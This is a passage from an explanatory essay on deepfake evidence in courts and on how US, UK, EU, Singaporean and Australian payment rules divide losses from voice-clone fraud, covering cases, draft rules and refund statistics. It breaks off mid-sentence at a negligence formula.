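In a US federal court, a party who offers a recording must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is genuine. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If so, the jury hears the recording and decides whether it is genuine.

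One witness is usually enough to authenticate a voice. Rule 901 accepts the opinion of anyone who has heard the person speak, even if only by telephone, in circumstances that linked the voice to them. Most states have similar rules. These rules keep pretrial arguments short and work well as long as forgery is hard enough to be rare.

### A disputed voicemail

Suppose a warehouse worker sues for $8,000 in overtime and offers a voicemail in which her manager promises to pay it. A former colleague testifies that the voice is the manager's. The manager says he never left the message. The colleague's testimony is enough to authenticate the voicemail under Rule 901, so the jury will hear it, and each juror has to decide how much weight to give that testimony.

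Probability theory gives a way to work this out. A juror's odds that the voicemail is genuine should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if genuine ÷ chance of this evidence if fake)

Suppose a juror starts at even odds that the message is genuine, and the colleague would recognise a genuine message 95% of the time. If a forger had to find a human mimic, the colleague might be fooled 10% of the time. The testimony then multiplies the odds by 9.5, and the juror should be about 90% sure. If a cloning tool fools the colleague 80% of the time, the rate for listeners in the experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, the testimony multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The juror should then be only about 54% sure, even though the colleague is as honest and certain as before.

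Now the manager produces phone records that show no call that day. Records have gaps and people misremember dates, so suppose this evidence is only three times as likely if the message is fake as if it is real.

| How a forger would have to fake the voice | Chance that a fake fools the colleague | Juror's belief after the testimony | Juror's belief after the phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a mimic | 10% | 90% | 76% |
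| Use a cloning tool | 80% | 54% | 28% |

Someone who has worked beside the manager for years may do better than listeners in an experiment. Jurors would seldom start at even odds, because most litigants don't forge evidence. A juror who started 95% sure would still be 88% sure at the end, even with cloning tools on sale. So how much a juror should worry depends heavily on how common fakes are.

### Fabricated witnesses in California

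In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, plaintiffs representing themselves asked the court to rule for them without a trial and filed videos of witnesses in support. The case may be one of the first documented in which a party offered a deepfake as genuine evidence, according to Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski found the fakes by watching them. According to extracts from the ruling published by EDRM, an organisation for people who work with electronic evidence, the speaker in two exhibits showed no facial expression and the footage looped, while a third exhibit seemed to show the same woman in a real conversation. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* adds that her mouth didn't match her words. At a hearing in June 2025, one of the plaintiffs mentioned that some of the witnesses were dead or that she couldn't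 reach them. The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves and also looked at the metadata, the technical details stored with a file, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera. eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that she pointed out that Apple's own AI features need a far newer phone, so they couldn't account for what the videos showed.

The judge dismissed the case on 9 September 2025. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, she considered a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe. The plaintiffs lost their claim, the other side had to answer fabricated testimony, and the court spent a hearing and several orders on it. Better fakes would have cost more, because someone would have had to hire an expert or the videos might have gone undetected.

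*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that fake evidence can lead to an indictment when the people who receive it have no reason to test it.

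### Calling genuine recordings fake

In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that deepfakes would also help people who falsely claim that real recordings are fake. The more the public knows about deepfakes, the easier it is to deny something one really said. They called this benefit the liar's dividend.

In the *Huang* case, Tesla's lawyers raised the possibility of deepfakes without offering evidence that the recordings at issue were fake. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California while running on Autopilot. His family wanted to question Elon Musk, the chief executive, about recorded public statements on how safely the cars drove themselves. The lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called the argument deeply troubling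 because it would let famous people disown whatever they had said in public, and she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled with the family in 2024.

Courts have mostly refused to reject real evidence just because someone claims it could be fake. The Iowa Supreme Court refused in 2026 in *State v. Amyda*, as Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, but police never found the device that made the video. The defendant argued that it could be a deepfake. The court upheld the conviction because the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video, and the defence had produced nothing to suggest that anyone had altered it.

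If the court had ruled the other way, the video would have been useless without the phone, which the abuser had every reason to throw away. But the decision is also hard on any innocent person in the same position. Signs of tampering are easiest to find in the original file or on the device. The defence had neither, so even a well-paid expert could have examined only a copy.

Baseless accusations of fakery can undo a trial. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, and a federal judge in New York threw out the judgment. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The federal judiciary's Advisory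 Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, cites both decisions as proof that judges can already deal with lawyers who tell a jury not to believe anything it sees.

Prosecutors can have the opposite problem of needing to prove that something is fake. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, takes the verdict as a sign that it has become hard to prove that AI made something. That may be right, but juries don't give reasons, and this one may have acquitted for a different reason.

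### How often do fakes appear, and who can spot them?

The best figures come from a January 2026 survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 (1.6%) had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reports. Most of the 15 had seen it only once.

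The survey counts challenges, so it leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. It also leaves out state courts, which hear nearly all divorces and evictions. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Litigants in those cases often have no lawyer, and a parent fighting over custody may have hours of recordings of the other parent's voice and be desperate enough to fake it. I expect state family courts see far more fakes than federal courts do, but there is no comparable count.

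People are poor at telling AI fakes from genuine material. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into genuine and AI-generated. Overall they did slightly worse than guessing. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as real and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training didn't help, and people were most confident about the type of material they judged worst. Juries have more to go on, since they also hear who made a recording, when and why. But if jurors are inclined to reject genuine video, they will be receptive to a lawyer who hints at deepfakes.

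Experts are less sure of themselves too. *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Hany Farid, probably the best-known specialist in digital forensics, has come to doubt his own abilities. At the Advisory Committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. She added that each company marks its output with its own system, so nobody can check a file against all of them at once. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the same panel that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Brinsa notes that both have worked on labelling AI content, the main alternative to detection. Their view of detection is informed, but it also favours their own work.

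Detection software could mislead a court even if it did as well on real fakes as it does on benchmarks. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings. If a court ran it on 1,000 exhibits of which 10 were fake, it would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine recordings, so only about 15% of flagged exhibits would be fake. If the court used it only where there was already good reason for suspicion, and half the exhibits were fake, about 95% of flagged exhibits would be fake. The software would therefore be of little use for routine screening but could help courts follow up on other evidence of fakery.

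### The proposed rules

The Advisory Committee has drafted a rule that follows this logic. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The court would then admit the exhibit only if the party offering it persuaded the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The challenger could still dispute an admitted exhibit before the jury.

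In the voicemail case, the manager's denial might not be enough to start the inquiry, but phone records that don't show the call might be. The worker would then have to convince the judge that the message is more than 50% likely to be genuine. According to the committee's draft note, a witness who recognises the item ordinarily won't be enough, because the witness can be fooled. With only her colleague's testimony, the probability in the table is 28%, so the jury would never hear the message. If only a mimic could have faked it, the probability would have been 76%.

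Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. The list includes odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the other party's known use of AI tools. Brinsa counts eight items on the list, at most two of which concern what a person can see or hear.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that is openly presented as AI output, such as a face-recognition match. An expert who presents the match has to show that the method is reliable, but no rule clearly requires this when the witness is a police officer who only ran the software. Rule 707 would apply the same standards in both cases, and the version revised in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. A deepfake detector's score is also AI output, so a litigant who wanted to show one to a jury would usually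 have to pay for an expert. A judge deciding whether to admit an exhibit isn't bound by most evidence rules and could consider the score without an expert.

Neither rule is in force. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received dozens of critical responses, including one from the American Bar Association, which called the rule redundant (LexVisio, 2026). In May 2026 the committee put it off for more study. The committee has never published Rule 901(c) for comment, but it has kept the draft ready since 2025 for quick use if problems arise, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

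Louisiana has adopted a different approach, a 2025 law that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. A lawyer who offers false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing this breaches a duty to the court if the lawyer knew or should have known. The client will normally pay for the lawyer's extra work. A similar law in California wouldn't have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, because they had no lawyer.

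Canada is relying on its existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new, non-binding guidance for judges. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it, and should decide based on the rest of the evidence. An Ontario court had already taken a similar approach in *R. v. Medow* (2025), rejecting unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators expect more fakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

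### Wait or act?

The committee's main reason for waiting is that courts have seen few cases. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that existing rules already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including AI ones, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He sees a gap only where ordinary witnesses repeat what an AI system told them, and would close it by extending the rule against hearsay. Two cases decided under existing rules fit his view. In *Mendones* the judge caught a fake, and in *Amyda* the court rejected an unsupported accusation. A special deepfake rule might also encourage litigants to invoke it, producing more of the pretrial fights it was meant to control.

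Those who want a rule now point out that rulemaking is slow. In 2024 Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, estimated that judges would wait at least three to five years for new tools, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. If good fakes are already passing unnoticed, the number of challenges will stay low, and a committee that waits for it to rise will wait too long. Keeping a finished draft in reserve is sensible because it saves drafting time, but the committee could still adopt it too late if fakes go unnoticed.

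Delfino also wants judges, instead of juries, to decide authenticity. The study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier weakens the case for this, at least if the reason is that judges are better at spotting fakes, because judges and lawyers did no better than anyone else. But a judge has time before trial to order a party to hand over a phone, or to hear from the company that carried the call.

### Who can afford to prove a recording is real?

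Courts don't publish what parties spend on forensic work, so the size of this cost is unknown, but it would clearly fall hardest on people with small claims. Suppose an examiner charges $5,000 to inspect the worker's phone and write a report, and that with the report she has a 60% chance of winning her $8,000. The claim is worth $4,800 to her, which is less than the report costs, and in the United States the winner usually can't recover an expert's fee from the loser. She should therefore drop the claim even if the voicemail is genuine. For a company with a $500,000 claim, the same report costs 1% of what is at stake.

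The manager's side spent very little, since it only needed a copy of its phone records. It may even avoid a hearing if the worker's lawyer warns her about the likely cost of an expert and she accepts a lower settlement. Federal courts can pay for an expert when a criminal defendant can't afford one, but most people in civil cases have no such help.

Much therefore depends on what a party must show before the other side has to prove that an exhibit is genuine. A demanding test protects the worker from an unsupported accusation, but it hurts a tenant whose landlord has offered a well-made fake, because she may have to hire an examiner to persuade the judge to look into it. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a lower threshold, under which the challenger would need only a specific, articulable reason for suspicion. That would help the tenant but leave the worker more exposed to unsupported accusations.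 No threshold protects both, though a court that appointed and paid its own examiner would come closer, at the taxpayer's expense.

Third parties hold some of the best evidence. A phone company has records of whether a call took place, and a messaging service or cloud account may hold the original file with its date. A litigant can demand these records through the court, but that takes a lawyer's time, and the company may have deleted them. Someone who kept only a forwarded copy of a genuine message may be unable to prove it is real, however much they spend.

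A challenge under draft Rule 901(c) would usually involve notice, time for the other side to respond and a hearing before trial, and the delay would add to the cost of the case. A landlord or employer with savings can generally wait longer than the person suing them.

The possibility of fakes also affects the public. In June 2026, two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress, and the judiciary's policymaking body raised deepfakes among its objections, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. The body had opposed cameras before, but deepfakes gave it another reason to keep them out, even though a genuine recording of a trial would be one way to show that a fake of it was false.

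## How do payment rules divide the loss from a fraud?

Hardly anyone who loses money to a cloned voice proves the fraud in court. Payment rules usually determine within days or weeks whether the bank or the customer bears the loss, and under most of them this depends on who gave the payment order. If an impostor gets into an account and sends money without the holder's consent, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank normally has to refund it. In authorised payment fraud, the fraudster deceives the holder into sending the money, and in most countries the holder bears the loss.

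A cloned voice can produce either an unauthorised or an authorised payment, even when the thief, the software and the amount are the same. If a thief clones a customer's voice and plays it to her bank, as journalists have done with their own voices, the payment is unauthorised. If the thief clones her son's voice and rings her about a car accident, she makes the transfer herself, so it is authorised.

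In some frauds, who bears the loss can depend heavily on whether the fraudster or the customer enters the transfer. A caller using the cloned voice of a bank adviser might get a customer to read out a passcode, then use it to send the money. American and EU rules generally treat that payment as unauthorised, though a European bank may argue that the customer was grossly negligent. If the caller instead persuades her to enter the transfer herself, the payment is authorised.

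### American consumers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, cover most electronic payments from personal accounts. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, and one who reports later can lose up to $500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it, there is no limit on later losses that an earlier report would have prevented. Fraud with a cloned voice involves no stolen card, so a customer who reports it within the 60 days should get everything back.

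The Act has an exception for one-off transfers arranged by talking to a bank employee on the telephone. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the exception to a $4,900 transfer even though the customer said somebody else had made the call. On that reasoning, a customer keeps the Act's protection if a thief uses a voice clone to get into online banking, but probably loses it if the thief uses the clone to persuade an employee to send the money.

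Coverage of wire transfers is also in dispute. The Act excludes transfers made by means of a wire service, and banks have long taken this exclusion to cover the whole transaction. New York's attorney general sued Citibank in 2024, arguing that the Act protects customers whose accounts fraudsters emptied by wire. In January 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let the main claim proceed. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025) reports his view that Congress meant to protect consumers from sophisticated frauds and thought banks were better able to bear the risk.

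According to Payments Dive, Oetken accepted the state's argument that an online wire is three separate transfers, the first of which takes money out of the customer's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had taken the same side. According to the CFPB's *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, the exclusion covers only the transfer between banks.

Citibank appealed to the Second Circuit. The judges seemed responsive to the bank when they heard the case in April 2026, Perera reports in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). They had not ruled by early May, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire Transfers* (2026). If Citibank wins, a consumer robbed by wire will have to rely on the rules for business payments, which favour the bank more.

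Customers who were tricked into paying recover nothing under the Act. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed a Texas man's suit over nearly $4 million that his family trusts lost in a romance scam. New York's attorney general has taken a different approach, suing the operator of Zelle, a bank-owned payment network, for allegedly enabling more than $1 billion in scams. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that a judge refused in July to dismiss that suit.

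### American businesses and the "commercially reasonable" test

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs business transfers. By default, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. It can shift the loss to the customer by showing that the two had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, that the procedure was commercially reasonable, and that the bank followed it in good faith.

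The customer can then shift the loss back by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's side, for example with the help of a dishonest employee or with information from a source the customer controlled. If the information did come from such a source, the customer can't shift the loss back, even if it wasn't at fault for the leak. It's unclear how this rule applies to copied voices. A thief who copied a finance director's voice from a radio interview didn't take it from a source the firm controlled, but one who copied it from a video on the firm's own website arguably did.

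A judge, not a jury, decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. Under Article 4A, the judge must consider the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. According to the official commentary, a procedure doesn't have to be the best available.

In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), an appeals court held that a bank's security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. Thieves had taken about $589,000 from a Maine building firm through its online account, and about $345,000 was never recovered. The bank asked security questions on every payment over $1, which gave malicious software frequent chances to record the answers. The bank's system had flagged the payments as very risky, but nobody looked at the warnings or told the firm.

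*Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) reached the opposite result. The bank had offered a Missouri firm a setting that required two employees to approve each payment, and the firm declined it in writing. Thieves then sent $440,000 to Cyprus, and the firm bore the loss.

The test doesn't help when a real employee with authority makes the payment, so a firm deceived in the way Arup was would bear its own loss.

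### Does a voice check stay reasonable after it has failed in public?

Amendments drafted in 2022, which many states have adopted, list sounds and biometrics as things a security procedure can use. A voice check can therefore qualify, but courts have not yet decided a leading case on voice checks fooled by cloned voices.

A bank could argue that the few published tests prove little and that other banks still use voice checks. The second argument would carry some weight because general use matters under the law. As a result, a public demonstration that a check fails does little by itself to change a bank's legal position. Each bank that pays for something better makes it harder for the others to defend keeping the check, but if the whole industry waits, they are all fairly safe.

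The customer also has good arguments, because courts judge whether the procedure was reasonable when the bank accepted the order, not when the parties signed the contract. Since the signing, OpenAI has warned banks about voice checks, and the US Treasury has sent them an alert about deepfakes. In *Patco* the court gave weight to federal guidance on authentication and to the better measures that other banks were already using, and it considered the procedure as a whole. A voice match followed by a call to a number on file is probably still reasonable, and a voice match alone is perhaps reasonable for a $500 payment. A bank that relied on voice alone in 2026 for a $2 million transfer to a new recipient would have a much weaker case.

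A bank can also protect itself cheaply by offering the call-back and recording that the customer refused it. After *Choice Escrow*, this shifts the loss to firms that refuse the call-back because it is slower, and some of them won't have understood what they were giving up.

The test matters less in consumer law, because a bank that owes a refund must pay it however good its check was. The bank therefore has a reason to replace a failing check before a judge criticises it.

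### Britain makes two banks share the loss

British banks already had to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, though they could deduct up to £35 if somebody had used a lost or stolen card or password. Customers whom fraudsters had tricked into paying depended on a voluntary code for refunds. In 2023, firms that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses and other firms repaid 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). APP stands for authorised push payment, the British name for authorised payment fraud.

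Since 7 October 2024, refunds have been compulsory. The customer's bank must normally repay within five business days. It then recovers half from the bank that received the money. It may deduct up to £100 and needn't repay more than £85,000 a claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, but neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies to someone whose vulnerability, such as illness or bereavement, made it harder to resist the scam.

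A woman who is tricked by a clone of her son's voice into sending £20,000 will therefore get back at least £19,900, provided the money goes to a UK account. If she sends it to a Spanish account, she will get nothing under the scheme, which covers only payments within the UK. The scheme also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Only individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim, so Arup would not qualify.

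The bigger change in Britain is that the receiving bank now pays half of what scam victims get back. At ABN AMRO, by contrast, strangers bore most of the cost of the false accounts. Suppose a stricter identity check costs a bank £600,000 a year and would keep out accounts that receive £2 million in refundable scam payments. Before the rule, the check would have saved the bank nothing in refunds. Now it saves up to £1 million, so the bank has a reason to buy it.

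### What happened to British fraud

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate the rules, collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of the market. In the first year of the rules, monthly scam losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to about 35,000, though small ones rose again in spring and summer 2025. Losses fell most at the firms that previously had the most fraud, as one would expect if the rules were working.

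Every firm came under the rules at the same time, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and concluded only that the rules explain at least part of the fall. The figures are also a poor measure of long investment scams, because many victims from that first year hadn't yet realised they had been scammed. The Payment Systems Regulator is more confident. Its *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams "due to the policy".

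Published refund rates run from 65% to 97% because they leave out different losses. Frontier found that victims got back 65% of all the money they lost to scams over Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counts only claims that qualify and gives 88%, or £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, though the losses in that calculation still include money above the cap and the £100 deductions. The regulator's 97% also covers only claims within the scheme. For someone who has just lost money, 65% is the more useful figure, since nobody knows in advance whether a claim will qualify. Banks treated 301,500 of 438,300 claims as refundable. Frontier also found that rates ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because firms recorded cases differently.

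Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This doesn't settle whether guaranteed refunds make customers careless, as some people had predicted, because only 24% of consumers had heard of the rules. Customers could still become careless as awareness spreads.

The rules cost the firms £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. Total refunds stayed about the same, because firms repaid a larger share of a smaller loss. Subtracting the prevention and administration costs from the £73 million fall gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, the range the regulator announced. Frontier also considered two less certain effects. Scams not yet reported may add £18 million to the benefit. Scams involving foreign accounts rose by £39 million a year, and fraudsters may have moved there because of the rules. Counting both effects in full changes the result to between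 a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the benefit is probably positive, because better AI tools would have pushed fraud up if nothing had changed, which is plausible but has not been measured.

The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on applying the rules more consistently, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

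### The EU will refund victims of fake bank calls

The EU's current directive, from 2015, requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. The customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive gives customers no general right to a refund for authorised payment fraud. Consumers bear 86% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers, according to *Win for consumers with new bank liability*, a press release from Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that wanted stricter rules.

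A new EU regulation is close to adoption. Member states approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but the Parliament still has to vote on it (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). If it enters into force early in 2027, customers will have the new rights from around the end of 2028.

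Under the text that negotiators agreed in April, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a payment is unauthorised if a third party started or altered it without the customer's consent, even with the customer's real passwords. The bank has to prove otherwise, and a record that the payment passed its security check isn't necessarily enough. This helps victims of voice cloning, because the bank's log will normally show that the cloned voice passed the check.

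The regulation also entitles consumers to a full refund for one kind of authorised payment fraud, in which the fraudster pretends to be the consumer's own bank and uses a channel associated with it, such as its telephone number or a copy of its website. The consumer must report the fraud to the bank and the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it proves the consumer was grossly negligent. In judging that, it should consider how new and complex the fraud was, so a convincing clone ought to count in the consumer's favour.

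This covers fraud by a caller posing as a bank adviser, but not by one using a relative's cloned voice. It wouldn't have helped Massimo Moratti, who paid a caller using the cloned voice of Italy's defence minister. It also may not cover a caller who claims to be from the bank but rings from an unrelated number. The preamble explains that refunding every fraud would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful.

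Unlike under the British rules, the victim's own bank pays this entire refund, so the bank that opened the fraudster's account has less to lose. The fraudster's bank pays only in particular cases, such as when it wrongly confirms that the recipient's name matches the account number. A victim misled by a faulty name check is entitled to a full refund, whoever the caller pretended to be.

### Singapore and Australia look for a broken duty

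Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, assigns the loss according to whether the bank and the telecoms firm met their duties. A bank must, among other things, delay risky account activity for 12 hours after a customer sets up a new security token, send alerts about outgoing payments and let customers freeze their accounts at any time. Telecoms firms must block text messages from unapproved senders and filter known phishing links. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm didn't, the telecoms firm bears the loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears it.

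The framework covers only phishing, in which a thief uses a fake website or message to get a customer's passwords and then empties the account. It excludes payments that the customer authorised. It also doesn't fit cases where a cloned voice passes the bank's check, because the thief needn't have phished anyone. Separate guidelines apply to those cases and protect customers who were not at fault. They cover the full loss if the bank was to blame. Otherwise, the protection is clear only for losses up to S$1,000.

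Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers people who were deceived into paying. Once the government designates an industry, its businesses must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with maximum penalties above A$50 million. The government chose banks, telecoms firms and some digital platforms, including social media, as the first industries, but the Treasury was still consulting on designations and detailed codes in late 2025. Victims have no automatic right to a refund and must show, through a complaints body or in court, that a business broke its duties. For unauthorised payments, most Australian banks follow a voluntary code under which they refund customers who clearly didn't contribute to the loss.

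### One loss of £20,000, seven sets of rules

The table assumes a customer who reports the fraud promptly, took reasonable care and lost the money through a domestic transfer. For a business, the equivalent of the "relative" is a cloned director who deceives an employee.

| Rules | A clone of the customer passes the bank's check | A clone of a relative persuades the customer to pay |
|---|---|---|
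| US, consumers | bank refunds £20,000, but disputed if the money left by wire or an employee took the order by telephone | customer loses £20,000 |
| US, businesses | bank bears it, unless it followed an agreed and commercially reasonable procedure in good faith | firm loses £20,000 |
| UK | bank refunds £20,000 | customer gets back at least £19,900, and the two banks share the cost |
| EU, current | bank refunds £20,000, less at most €50 | customer usually loses £20,000 |
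| EU, new regulation | bank refunds £20,000, less at most €50 | customer loses £20,000, unless a faulty name check misled them |
| Singapore | bank refunds £20,000 if it was at fault, otherwise only a small part is clearly protected | customer loses £20,000 |
| Australia | bank refunds £20,000 if the customer clearly didn't contribute | customer loses £20,000, unless a business broke its duties |

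The rules in the middle column are fairly uniform for consumers. Only Britain routinely repays nearly all the losses in the right-hand column. Elsewhere, a bank that makes its own checks harder to fool may lead fraudsters to target its customers instead, and it doesn't have to refund those customers' losses.

### Telecoms firms, platforms and AI developers

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin on other companies' networks. Some of the people Frontier interviewed made this point, and David Geale, who runs the British regulator, has called for "a step-change" from technology and telecoms firms. Neither industry shares the cost of British refunds. Lui and Miglionico point out in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to tackle fraudulent content but gives victims no direct claim against them.

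The EU's regulation goes further by requiring telecoms firms to take measures against callers who fake a bank's number, and the largest platforms and search engines to check that anyone advertising financial services is authorised to sell them. When negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* said that platforms would owe money to banks that had refunded customers if the platforms had known about the fraudulent content and left it up. The articles on impersonation and cooperation in the April text contain no repayment clause, so a bank would need another legal basis to claim the money from a platform.

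The Greens called the deal a missed opportunity, and a technology industry group said it sided with "Big Banks and Telcos", according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*.

None of these regimes makes an AI developer pay because fraudsters used its model. The EU's rules will apply to Google as a search engine operator and Meta as the owner of Facebook, but for the advertisements they carry, not the models they build. One article makes technical suppliers liable, up to the value of the payment, if they fail to provide the services a bank needs for strong customer authentication. That could apply to the vendor of a voice check, though the article seems to be aimed at services that are missing or down rather than a working service that fails to detect a fraud.

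European regulators have signalled that the Digital Operational Resilience Act could bring specialist AI companies under direct financial supervision, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). They are concerned that banks depend on these companies as suppliers. Supervisors could ask whether a model that a bank uses is reliable and secure, but that wouldn't give the bank a claim against the AI company when somebody else uses the same model to defraud the bank's customers.

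## Can the losers recover from the model's developer?

Payment rules determine whether a bank or its customer bears a fraud loss, but neither can use them to pass the loss on to the company whose model made the fake. To do that, the loser has to sue, usually for negligence, a tort claim that does not require a contract between the parties. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, broke that duty, and so caused a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

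Suppose a thief uses the voice feature of a general-purpose model to copy a customer's voice, gets past her bank's voice verification system and takes $400,000. The bank refunds her, spends $3 million replacing the system, and sues the developer for both amounts. No leading decision deals with facts like these, so both sides would have to argue from older cases, many of them about stolen card numbers and impostors.

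### Does the developer owe the bank a duty?

The bank would argue that anyone whose own conduct creates a foreseeable danger must take reasonable care to protect the people endangered. Many American courts start from that rule. The danger here was easy to foresee, since OpenAI advised banks in 2024 to phase out voice checks.

The developer would cite *Huggins v. Citibank* (reproduced on FindLaw), a 2003 decision of South Carolina's Supreme Court, in its defense. An impostor had obtained credit cards in Kenneth Huggins's name, and debt collectors pursued Huggins, who sued three card issuers for not checking who was applying. The court accepted that the harm was foreseeable and that closer checks would have prevented some identity theft. But it found that the issuers owed Huggins no duty, because he wasn't their customer and the link between an issuer and a possible victim was "far too attenuated",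 and it left the problem to legislatures.

The banks won that case, and its reasoning would now help a developer if they sued one, because a card issuer at least handled an application in Huggins's name, while the developer may never have heard of the bank or its customer.

Other courts have been more willing to find a duty. In *Murray v. Bank of America* (2003), decided four months before *Huggins*, the Court of Appeals of South Carolina upheld a $300,000 verdict against a bank that had let an impostor open an account in Margaret Murray's name. In 2007 a federal court in Tennessee held that a card issuer must take reasonable care to verify an application. *The Negligent Enablement of Imposter Fraud* (Howard, 2005) argued that courts should recognise the claim that Huggins lost. These authorities give a bank suing a developer only limited help, because they concern firms whose job included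 checking identity, and a developer would say that checking the caller was the bank's job.

### Was the developer careless?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

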